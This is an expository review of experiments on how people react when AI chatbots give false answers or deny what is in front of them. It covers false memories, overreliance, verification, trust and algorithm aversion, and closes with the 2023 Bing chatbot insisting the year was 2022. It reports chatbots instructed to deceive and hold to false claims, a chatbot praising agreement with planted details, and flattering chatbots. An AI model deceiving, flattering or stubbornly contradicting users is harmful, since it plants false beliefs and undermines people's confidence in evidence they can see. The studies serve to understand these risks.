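Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), with Loftus as a co-author, used the three-stage experiment to test chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. In the study, 200 people watched a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played a short game of Pac-Man. Next, 50 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online survey. Five questions were misleading, including one about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Another 50 people answered the same questions from a scripted "AI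 police chatbot", and a third 50 answered them from a version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and also commented on each answer. The remaining 50 got no questions at this stage.

Everyone then answered questions about the video, and the researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on one of the five false details. They repeated the test a week later with the 194 people who returned.

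| Condition | False memories on the same day | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Misleading survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five critical answers, so the generative chatbot misled people on an average of 1.8 of the five questions. The scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly, so putting the questions in a chat window did little by itself. Most of the extra effect probably came from the generated comments. For example, if someone agreed that there had been a camera, the chatbot congratulated them, repeated the detail about the car, and explained why it might help the investigation.

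Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories induced by the generative chatbot held steady over the week. But people who had been asked no misleading questions made more errors after a week, through ordinary forgetting. The chatbot group's error rate was about 26 percentage points higher than theirs at first, but only 16 points higher a week later. The gap between the chatbot group and the survey group, which had also made fewer errors, roughly halved.

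On a scale from 0 to 3, average confidence in false memories was 1.02 with the generative chatbot and 0.48 with no questions. A week later, the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. Every false memory counted for at least 1 under the scoring rule, so averages below 1 must include zeros for people who had no false memories. Part of the difference in confidence scores is therefore a difference in how many people were misled. Confidence in true memories was much the same in all four groups.

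People's ratings of the AI's trustworthiness did not significantly predict how many false memories they formed. With 200 participants, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but the result fits the finding that people's attitudes to a source don't reliably predict how much they adopt from it.

Some participants counted as having false memories may have only accepted the chatbot's suggestion. They believed they were talking to a police system, and the chatbot sometimes referred to evidence or records. A person who could not recall a tattoo might reasonably have answered "yes" because the police seemed to know about one. The study had no equivalent of McCloskey and Zaragoza's test or of the point betting in the 2026 replication, so its results don't show whose memories had changed.

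The design also provides little evidence about denials. The chatbot mostly asked about things that had not happened and praised people who agreed. It was also instructed to push back when an answer conflicted with the story it had been given, and the paper describes one such exchange. A participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that the answer did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. This is close to a false denial, but it is a single case, and the published percentages don't separate people the chatbot contradicted from those it praised.

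A later study by much the same team, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), used written material. In it, 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting. Some then read an AI-written summary, and others discussed the article with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The AI was honest with two of these four groups and mixed false points with true ones for the other two. A fifth group had no contact with the AI. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, including five about the false points.

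People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, a difference that could have been due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the study can't rule out that misleading summaries do some harm, but the misleading chatbot was clearly worse.

People who talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in their memories, including the accurate ones. In the robbery study, confidence in true memories did not change. That study's chatbot focused on five false details, whereas this one spread its errors through a discussion of the whole article, which may have left people unsure which parts they had really read.

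Both chatbots misled people mainly by adding false details. Removing a true detail from memory by denying it may be harder. People can picture an invented getaway car and later mistake the image for a memory, but a denial such as "there was no such clause" gives them nothing to picture. The stop-sign experiments combine the two, because a question that mentions a yield sign implies that there was no stop sign and also supplies a replacement. An assistant that tells the tenant "the lease says 12 hours, not 24" also denies one detail and supplies another, so the memory experiments are a better guide to that reply than to a bare denial.

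## Chatbot experiments with false answers and a source to check

In the robbery and article experiments, participants could compare the chatbot's claims only with their memories, whereas a tenant with the lease open can reread page 31. In several recent experiments, a chatbot gave people false answers while they could still consult the source or find it with a short search. In some of these, researchers recorded who went back to the source.

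### An assistant that turned false in the third round

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people in the US and UK gave 8,253 answers to questions about online videos. Each person completed three rounds in random order, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three videos and three questions, such as how many suspects in the robbery faced preliminary charges. Some participants watched videos of less than a minute, and the others watched videos of one to five minutes. All participants typed their answers and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

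One group had only the videos. The other two could also question an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and had access to the same videos. People in these two groups could watch, ask, do both or do neither. In the third round, without warning, the researchers instructed one group's assistant to give plausible wrong answers, refer to real moments in the videos, never hedge, and stick to any false claim it had made. Its accuracy fell from more than 90% in the first two rounds to between 8% and 10%.

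When people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer, those with the false assistant were less accurate than those with no AI, by 9.4 percentage points for short videos and 5.1 for long ones. When they hadn't watched it, the gaps were 29.1 and 32.5 points, and those with the false assistant got only about 20% of the questions right. The false assistant led people to miss questions they could have got right without it, since people with no AI who skipped the relevant part still got about half right, presumably from general knowledge, the rest of the videos or a search elsewhere.

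Participants' average confidence was near 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups. It was slightly lower when people hadn't watched the relevant part, but it hardly depended on whether they had an assistant or whether the assistant's answers were true.

While the assistant was accurate, it saved time and raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among answers given without watching the relevant part of the video. In the group whose assistant stayed accurate, the share of answers that relied on it alone rose from 22% in the first round to 42% in the third for short videos, and from 37% to 59% for long ones. Møller and colleagues stress that their results reflect trust built over two helpful rounds, so an assistant that gave false answers from the start might mislead people less.

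Some people did check. In the third round, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of questions about short videos if it was accurate, and for 15.7% if it was false. For long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. These percentages are shares of all questions, including those for which people never asked the assistant or had already watched the video. The published counts also give the rates among people who asked the assistant first:

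| What people did after asking the assistant first (third round) | Accurate assistant | False assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Short videos: watched the relevant part | 15% | 27% |
| Short videos: opened a video but missed that part | 2% | 4% |
| Long videos: watched the relevant part | 14% | 20% |
| Long videos: opened a video but missed that part | 2% | 7% |

The false answers evidently made some people suspicious, but about 70% of those who asked first still never opened a video. When the videos were long, about a quarter of those who opened one missed the part they needed. A tenant who doubts the assistant but has to search forty pages may also miss the relevant part. A page number in the assistant's answer would help only if it were correct.

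### Watching was a choice

The smaller drop only weakly supports the conclusion that people who have seen the evidence mostly resist a false answer, because the researchers assigned people to an assistant but let them choose whether to watch. Those who watched may have been more careful, more interested in the topic or already suspicious of the assistant, and any of these could have made them more accurate.

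Many of them also never received a false answer. In the third round, people who had watched the relevant part gave about half of their answers without asking the assistant about that question. If those answers were as accurate as the answers of people who watched without an AI, accuracy in the other half must have fallen by about 19 points for short videos and just under 10 for long ones, roughly twice the published figures.

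Even these larger figures combine people who asked the assistant before seeing a video that contradicted its answer with people who watched the video first. Watching first is closer to having an AI contradict what someone saw, but it accounts for only 70 of the 903 answers given with the false assistant. Some of the people who watched first may also have asked because they had missed the detail, in which case they had no observation for the assistant to contradict. The assistant also left people to notice any conflict between its answer and the video themselves, rather than telling them they were wrong.

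A direct test would have everyone watch the relevant part of a clip and write down an answer before seeing any AI reply. The researchers would then randomly assign those who answered correctly to receive a flat contradiction, a hedged one or no reply, and ask everyone the question again. The no-reply group is needed because people sometimes change their answers when they hear a question twice. The clip should stay on screen for half of each group and disappear for the other half. Recording who replayed it would help separate people who didn't check from those who discounted the evidence. The assistant should also correct some people who answered wrongly, so that participants don't learn to dismiss every contradiction.

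The test would need to be fairly large. If 5% of people gave way to one kind of reply and 10% to another, the researchers would need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person gave one answer.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People without good evidence can also decline to answer, but most experiments on AI advice don't let them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could always decline. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and they chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong.

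Participants did not have the films in front of them, so at most the AI contradicted what someone remembered from a film, rather than falsely denying shared evidence.

In the first experiment, 36% of responses were "I don't know" or equivalent when people had no AI, compared with 6% when they could consult one. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded answers. In that experiment, 44% of responses were "I don't know" or equivalent without AI and 3% with it.

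The other three experiments also tested payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically with every question.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
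| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with an AI more accurate in all three experiments. When consulting the AI was optional, payment also made them consult it slightly less often (in the fourth experiment, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3). But even with payment, people with the AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it, and they got fewer answers right. The researchers had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when an AI was available, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

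Under these payment rules, declining a question costs nothing, so a person should answer only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the averages in the fourth experiment, paid participants with an AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without one.

In the third experiment, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 for people without an AI and 75.9 for people with one. People who decline to answer presumably report little confidence, but they were too few to explain much of this gap. Even if all of them had reported zero, the average for the remaining answers without AI would have been only about 36.

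Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI here can't have been sensible delegation, because its answers were usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Three more capable models often answered most of the same questions correctly, and someone used to such models might reasonably expect an answer to be more likely right than wrong. People who think a source is decent can be expected to say "I don't know" less often after it gives them an answer.

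The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. Without payment, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI, so it must have led them to wrong answers on many questions they would otherwise have got right. Of the AI's 18 recorded answers, one was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white uniform, but with blue trim). Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6% to 11%, and unpaid participants with the AI scored 7% to 11%, which suggests that they followed it closely. They may have set aside what they remembered (discounting) or never tried to remember it once an answer was available (failure to check), though the evidence here was their own memory.

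### Puzzles that people can check themselves

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that contain all the information needed to check an answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, but it requires some arithmetic rather than just reading a line.

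Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles of this type. Most could consult a version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions that made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*, which they distinguish from deliberately handing over a task, as people do with a calculator.

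In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they did consult it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. They rated their overall confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

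The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant caused errors that people would otherwise have avoided, because its wrong answer was the one that people often reach without help. Participants consulted it on 53% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they ended up with its wrong answer on about 42% of them. But their accuracy was only 14 points lower than that of people working alone. If the assistant had no other effect, about a third of the wrong answers that people took from it would have been right without it.

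The experiments also don't directly measure how carefully participants scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Someone who copied an answer without thinking would produce the same data as someone who read the explanation and found it convincing. "Surrender" is therefore an interpretation of why participants so often followed the chatbot, and it probably fits some of them better than others.

A 30-second limit in the second experiment lowered accuracy but had no clear effect on how often people followed the assistant's wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without it). In the third experiment, people rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received when they were paid for right answers and given immediate feedback after each puzzle, compared with 20% without payment and feedback.

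Payment and feedback made people try harder or think better on the puzzles in general, so their higher accuracy with a wrong assistant doesn't by itself show that they were better protected from false answers. On a single puzzle without the assistant, accuracy was 42.4% in the ordinary condition and 64.2% with payment and feedback. On puzzles where the assistant was set to be wrong, the figures were 30.7% and 45.5%. Accuracy was therefore about 12 points lower with a wrong assistant than alone in the ordinary condition, and 19 points lower with payment and feedback. The difference between these gaps could be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from false answers.

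### How often people check AI search answers

In ordinary use, the source is often a website that the person has to find and open. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 US crowd-workers choose between pairs of SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One condition gave people a conventional search engine with links, and the other gave them a tool that answered in sentences and ran on GPT-3.5, a much older model than current ones.

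People with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer searches and were more satisfied. When the tool's information was reliable, they chose about as well as people with the search engine. In the last of the five choices, the tool tended to report a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. The 4Runner had the most space but appeared to have the least, and the researchers found that people relied too much on the wrong figure. The mistake is hard to notice because the figure is correct for a different measurement. An assistant can make the same kind of mistake with a lease by quoting the notice period for repairs when the tenant asked about inspections.

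In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful statements in colour helped people notice such errors. But checking was harder with the AI tool in these experiments than with a search engine that provides links, so some of the overreliance may have come from the extra effort of finding a source.

*The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was right for about half the questions and wrong for the others. A button next to the answer made checking easier by opening a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which sites participants visited.

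People tended to check either all six answers or none. Eighty-two opened a site other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open such sites. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened them.

In the video experiment, by contrast, people checked more when the assistant's answer was false. One likely reason is that the multiple-choice study used wrong answers that many websites repeat, such as that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror (it was bottlenose dolphins). Most people would find nothing odd about these answers, whereas people in the video study had sometimes seen enough to find a false answer implausible.

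Participants probably checked more often than people do in everyday life. Most people dropped out after learning they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording the sites they visited. The study also excluded some people who had apparently made no effort, which would raise the average.

Opening more websites did not predict more right answers, partly because websites disagree on the questions asked. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use those tools, and the people who used them may have differed in other ways. A video or a lease can settle a factual question in a way that conflicting search results can't, so these findings don't imply that checking shared evidence is useless.

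### Confident wording and objections

The false assistant in the video experiment never hedged, and the one in the puzzle experiments stated its errors confidently. None of these experiments tested a more cautious tone for comparison, so they can't show how much the confidence contributed. The video assistant's references to real moments in the video may also have helped persuade people. Møller and colleagues cite a large experiment by Li and Aral in which links and citations raised people's trust in AI search, even when the links and citations were wrong.

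In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, participants answered medical questions with help from an AI that sometimes expressed uncertainty, and they could also consult other sources. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. But according to *The Decision to Verify*, uncertainty did not prompt people to look for more information, and those with the AI were less accurate overall than those without it. Hedging may therefore make people rely more on their own judgment without leading them to check the source. A hedge might prompt more checking when the source is already on the screen, because looking at it again takes less effort than starting a web search.

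*The Decision to Verify* tested the effect of a friendly tone. Half the participants saw plain answers, and the other half saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening that called the question amazing. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the friendly version. The authors treat this as a hidden influence on overreliance because hardly any participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions.

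The evidence that the friendly tone specifically increased agreement with wrong answers is weak. It increased agreement with right answers by almost as much, though that effect and the effect for all answers combined both narrowly missed statistical significance. The tone also had no significant effect on people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. The simplest reading is that friendliness may make people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which helps them when it is right.

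None of the experiments described here tested what happens when an AI repeats a false denial after a person objects. The answers about films were recorded, so the AI could not respond to objections. People in the video study could argue with the assistant, which was instructed to stick to its false claims, but the results don't separate those who argued from those who didn't. In the multiple-choice study, about 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message. The rest talked to a live model with web search, which might have corrected the original error.

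Testing this would require adding one step to the experiment in which everyone watches the clip first. After the assistant contradicts them, participants would all send the same short objection, stating when the detail appears in the clip. The assistant would then be randomly assigned to repeat its claim, withdraw it, or say that it could not find the detail.

It is unclear how people would respond to a second denial. In the experiment with the filmed bank robbery, a single witness who repeated a false claim misled people more than one who made it once, which suggests that repetition would persuade some people. But those participants could not watch the robbery again. People who have just replayed the clip might instead take the second denial as a sign that the assistant is working from a different file, or from no file at all.

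## Measurements of trust and self-confidence after a disagreement

A tenant who rejects the assistant's denial keeps the right answer, but the exchange can still affect them. They might file the complaint but later have doubts about the clause, or call the assistant useless but ask it about the deposit the next morning. Whether people change their answer, how sure they are afterwards, how much they say they trust the AI, and whether they rely on it next time are four different outcomes. News reports often call all of them "trust", but one can rise while another falls.

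### Keeping an answer while doubting it

An experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026, measured the first two outcomes separately. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the procedure. Each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player, and predicted how much the player had given them. After rating their confidence, they saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI and made a final prediction. The researchers, not an algorithm, had set the estimate above or below each participant's first prediction.

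Participants were less confident after seeing the advice, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. Lower confidence after rejecting advice is not in itself a sign of harm, because sensible reasoning can produce the same pattern. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who is 90% sure of their answer and hears the AI disagree should keep it, but should now be only about 69% sure, a loss of 21 points. Someone who is 60% sure should switch, and can then be about 73% sure of the new answer, a gain of 13 points.

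The drop may also be partly an artefact, because people who reject advice tend to be more confident to begin with, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people give them a second time. The experiment did not include a group that received no advice, so it could not measure how much confidence would have fallen anyway.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also examined how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy. Where the match was good, 48% of people with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Where it was poor, confidence made less difference. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes reliance as the result of weighing confidence in the system against self-confidence, and cites recent work suggesting that self-confidence may matter more. If so, people who can tell when they are right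 have some protection against a false denial, even if they think highly of the AI.

These participants were guessing a stranger's generosity from a brief chat and had nothing to check their guesses against, so a confident person could easily be wrong. The same loss of confidence would be harder to justify in a tenant looking at a legible sentence. In the film and puzzle experiments, wrong AI answers were associated with higher confidence, but many of those participants had no firm answer of their own for the AI to contradict.

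### Disagreeing without arguing

A 2026 University of Michigan study found that people tended to keep their view when an AI disagreed with them. Other experiments from the same year seem to suggest the opposite. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes work by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants talked with an AI instructed to change their minds. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and were more persuaded than those who believed they were talking to a person.

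Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine they think can't be persuaded. Arguing also strengthens people's original position by making them think of reasons for it. Participants argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer.

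The two results are compatible because Tomaino compared an AI with a supposed human. People could keep their view most of the time with either and still give way somewhat more often to the AI. The topics may matter too, since Tomaino's example is whether morning or evening exercise is better, which no document can settle.

Arguing can also make people look again at evidence they have at hand. A tenant who wants to object, for example, has to find page 31 and quote it. If people object less to an AI because objecting seems pointless, they may also check less. An assistant that repeats its denial would confirm their impression that it can't be persuaded.

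### Disagreement lowers ratings whoever is right

People can like an AI less for contradicting them, even when it is right. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* of chatbots that flatter users who ask for advice about personal conflicts. Users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, yet they preferred the agreeable AI. If users rate an assistant partly by how often it sides with them, researchers can't tell from a low rating after a contradiction whether users caught an error or resented a correction.

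When an AI contradicts another person, people may think less of that person. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports an experiment in which 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who then consulted an AI for a second opinion. When the AI agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. They had no independent way to tell which was mistaken. A landlord's agent could lose credibility in the same way if an AI denied that a clause the agent had cited was in the lease, at least until someone checked.

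### What people say they trust and what they follow

The clearest evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour comes from three investment-game experiments with more than 1,250 people, which Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), most participants said beforehand that they would rather get financial advice from a person. They then made a provisional investment with real money, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. They took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less.

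*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, an earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), gives more detail on two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. The researchers calculated the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. The average was 0.43. At that weight, someone who had planned to invest 40 and heard a recommendation of 60 would end up at about 49. The same average could come from people who adopted the advice completely in some rounds and ignored it in others.

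The poster also shows that the preference for human advisers was slight, averaging 56.78 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. People with strong preferences followed their preferred kind of adviser more. The poster therefore supports the claim that a mild dislike of AI advice has little effect on behaviour, but not that committed opponents of AI follow its advice as readily as everyone else. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their stated preference between advisers.

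*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose an adviser, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this choice to uncertainty about what AI can do, which goes away when people see an actual recommendation.

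Knowledge at Wharton describes a similar change with ethical dilemmas. Of people asked in advance whether they would want advice from a human or a computer, 72% did not prefer the AI. The figure was 53% in a second group, which read both answers and knew their sources, and 46% in a third, which read them without knowing the sources. Most of the initial reluctance disappeared once people had answers to read, and knowing the sources accounted for perhaps seven percentage points.

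In a field experiment with a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a human banker had the final say over it than when it came from an AI alone. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice. People in a laboratory game risk a bonus, not their savings, so equal influence there may not carry over to larger decisions.

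A questionnaire score is thus a poor guide to whether someone will give in to a false denial. Two other studies found much the same thing. Skitka's students underrated an aid but followed its instructions even when these were contradicted, and in the robbery study, witnesses' trust in AI did not predict their false memories.

### Why people hold out in some experiments and give way in others

Many of the participants who resisted AI advice had already formed an opinion. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film details that most people could not recall, so participants often had no answer of their own to abandon when they accepted the AI's. Soleimanof and Neufeld made everyone commit to a prediction first, and the low-confidence group still changed their predictions much more than the high-confidence group. Committing first is not a reliable safeguard, since it gave almost no extra protection to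 the radiologists who saw secretly altered ratings.

People's reactions also depend on whether the question has a right answer. They can attribute a disagreement with an AI about a moral choice or an exercise routine to different values or priorities. But if the disagreement is about a count, one of the two has made a mistake, and many people assume that a computer counts better. The experiments with dots and picture cards described by PsyPost fit this explanation.

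Seeing the evidence helps people most when they can read it without effort. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, while promoting the better fund raised them by more than 20. The chatbot's influence did not weaken when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Paid human advisers also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively.

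Someone who has never compared funds may not see that one is strictly better than another. Evidence can therefore be available to people without their being able to interpret it at a glance. They can do so with a legible notice clause, but perhaps not with a failed test buried in an unfamiliar log.

These differences make the findings compatible, but they may not be why the results differ, because the studies also used different AIs, payments and populations. A proper test would vary prior opinion, type of question and visibility of the evidence within one experiment.

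### After someone catches an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in a paper of that name. In their experiments, participants and a statistical model forecast the same outcomes, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

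Schultze's *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* gives the usual explanation that people start with exaggerated expectations of an algorithm's accuracy and lose trust when they see it err. On this account, the high expectations that make people defer to an AI also make them turn away from it once they notice an error. However, choosing whether to be paid for one's own forecasts or the model's is all-or-nothing. Someone who would refuse to let a model make every forecast might still adjust their own forecast after seeing the model's.

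People can also lose trust in an AI that has made no mistake. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, the advantage of ChatGPT's recommendations weakened when participants saw interim investment results, because these distracted them from the quality of the advice. A sound investment can lose money by chance, so a poor result is a much weaker reason to lose trust than a false denial, which the page directly shows to be wrong.

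Confident errors seem to be especially damaging. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw an AI's stated confidence and bet on whether its answers were correct. A few confidently wrong answers damaged their trust and betting performance, and neither recovered easily. People were more forgiving when the AI was right but unsure, although both kinds of miscalibration had the same effect on their payoffs.

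At least two interventions have made people more willing to use imperfect algorithms. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 people, who used algorithms more when the algorithms were labeled as learning. Neither intervention gives people a way to tell which answers are wrong, and a label can increase reliance on a system whether or not the system is reliable.

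Explaining the error has the same drawback. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, found that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had learned why it might err. But the explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. If an assistant truthfully says that it received only the first twenty pages of a lease, the tenant knows which answers to doubt, but a plausible false excuse could restore trust just as well.

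### Whether one obvious error spoils later corrections

Errors that people find easy to spot reduce trust more than errors on hard questions. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006), participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. The aid missed easily visible targets for some participants and only difficult ones for others. Those who saw the aid miss easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall.

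This is the closest test of whether catching a false denial makes people reject later contradictions that are correct. The aid's misses on easy targets resembled denials of something in plain view, and the extra distrust spread to the questions on which people most needed help. However, the aid marked targets and did not argue, and it kept making errors during the task. A test with a chatbot would need to let people catch the AI in one false denial about a document, then have it correct a real mistake of theirs.

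People may be able to limit their distrust to certain types of question, since Dhuliawala and colleagues found that the same user could view an AI as more reliable for some types than for others. Limiting distrust this way would be a good response to a false denial caused by an incomplete upload, which is little evidence of how good the assistant's arithmetic or general knowledge is. Rejecting every later contradiction would usually be a mistake. In the earlier example of a person who is 95% reliable and an AI that is 99% reliable, the AI was right in 495 of 590 disagreements, so someone who always sided with themselves would avoid 95 errors but reject 495 valid corrections.

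### The comparison with gaslighting

Some users call it "gaslighting" when a chatbot insists that something in front of them isn't there. The word comes from *Gas Light*, a 1938 play in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is going mad, partly by denying that the lamps have dimmed. In *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting*, Abramson (2014) defines it as emotional manipulation in which the manipulator tries, consciously or not, to make someone feel that their perceptions, memories or beliefs are not just mistaken but utterly without grounds. On this definition, someone who is wrong and stubborn is gaslighting only if they are also trying to undermine the other person's standing as someone whose judgment counts.

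A model that received a truncated file has no evident aim of that kind. Its developers usually don't either, although a person could deliberately use a chatbot to gaslight someone. Other philosophers define gaslighting more broadly. *Allies Behaving Badly* (Veronica Ivy, 2017, published under the name McKinnon) argues that it can be unintentional, as when a well-meaning colleague responds to a report of mistreatment by suggesting that the person must have misperceived it. An assistant that tells the tenant "you may be misreading the page" does something similar, whether or not it has any intentions.

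Spear (2019), in *Epistemic Dimensions of Gaslighting*, focuses on the victim, who has to decide how much weight to give someone else's insistence that they are wrong. That problem is the same whether or not the source has motives. But gaslighting normally undermines a person's overall trust in their own judgment over weeks or years, often through a relationship they depend on. Soleimanof and Neufeld measured confidence in a single prediction, minutes after one piece of advice. Calling a false denial gaslighting therefore suggests lasting harm that their experiment could not have detected.

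## Cases from deployed systems

A wrong answer from an AI usually affects one participant for a few minutes in an experiment, but in ordinary use other people may repeat it, approve it or act on it. Some real incidents are documented well enough to show what the evidence was, how the system answered, what people did and what eventually corrected the error.

### Chatbots that denied the date and the news

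In February 2023, a post on Twitter accused Microsoft's new Bing chatbot of gaslighting a user about what year it was. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes the screenshots. The user had asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. It gave the current date as 12 February 2023 and said this was before December 2022. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user checked a phone calendar and objected, Bing suggested that the phone was malfunctioning and ended by recommending that the user apologise.

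Bing had access to the evidence, since its own reply included the correct date. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* reports that the chatbot also gave the correct date when someone asked for it directly. The user continued to believe the date on the phone, and nothing in the conversation corrected the chatbot's error. Silicon Republic notes that shared conversations like this are hard to verify, but several users and news sites reported similar replies. In its statement to Pringle, Microsoft didn't dispute the screenshots and said it expected mistakes during a preview.

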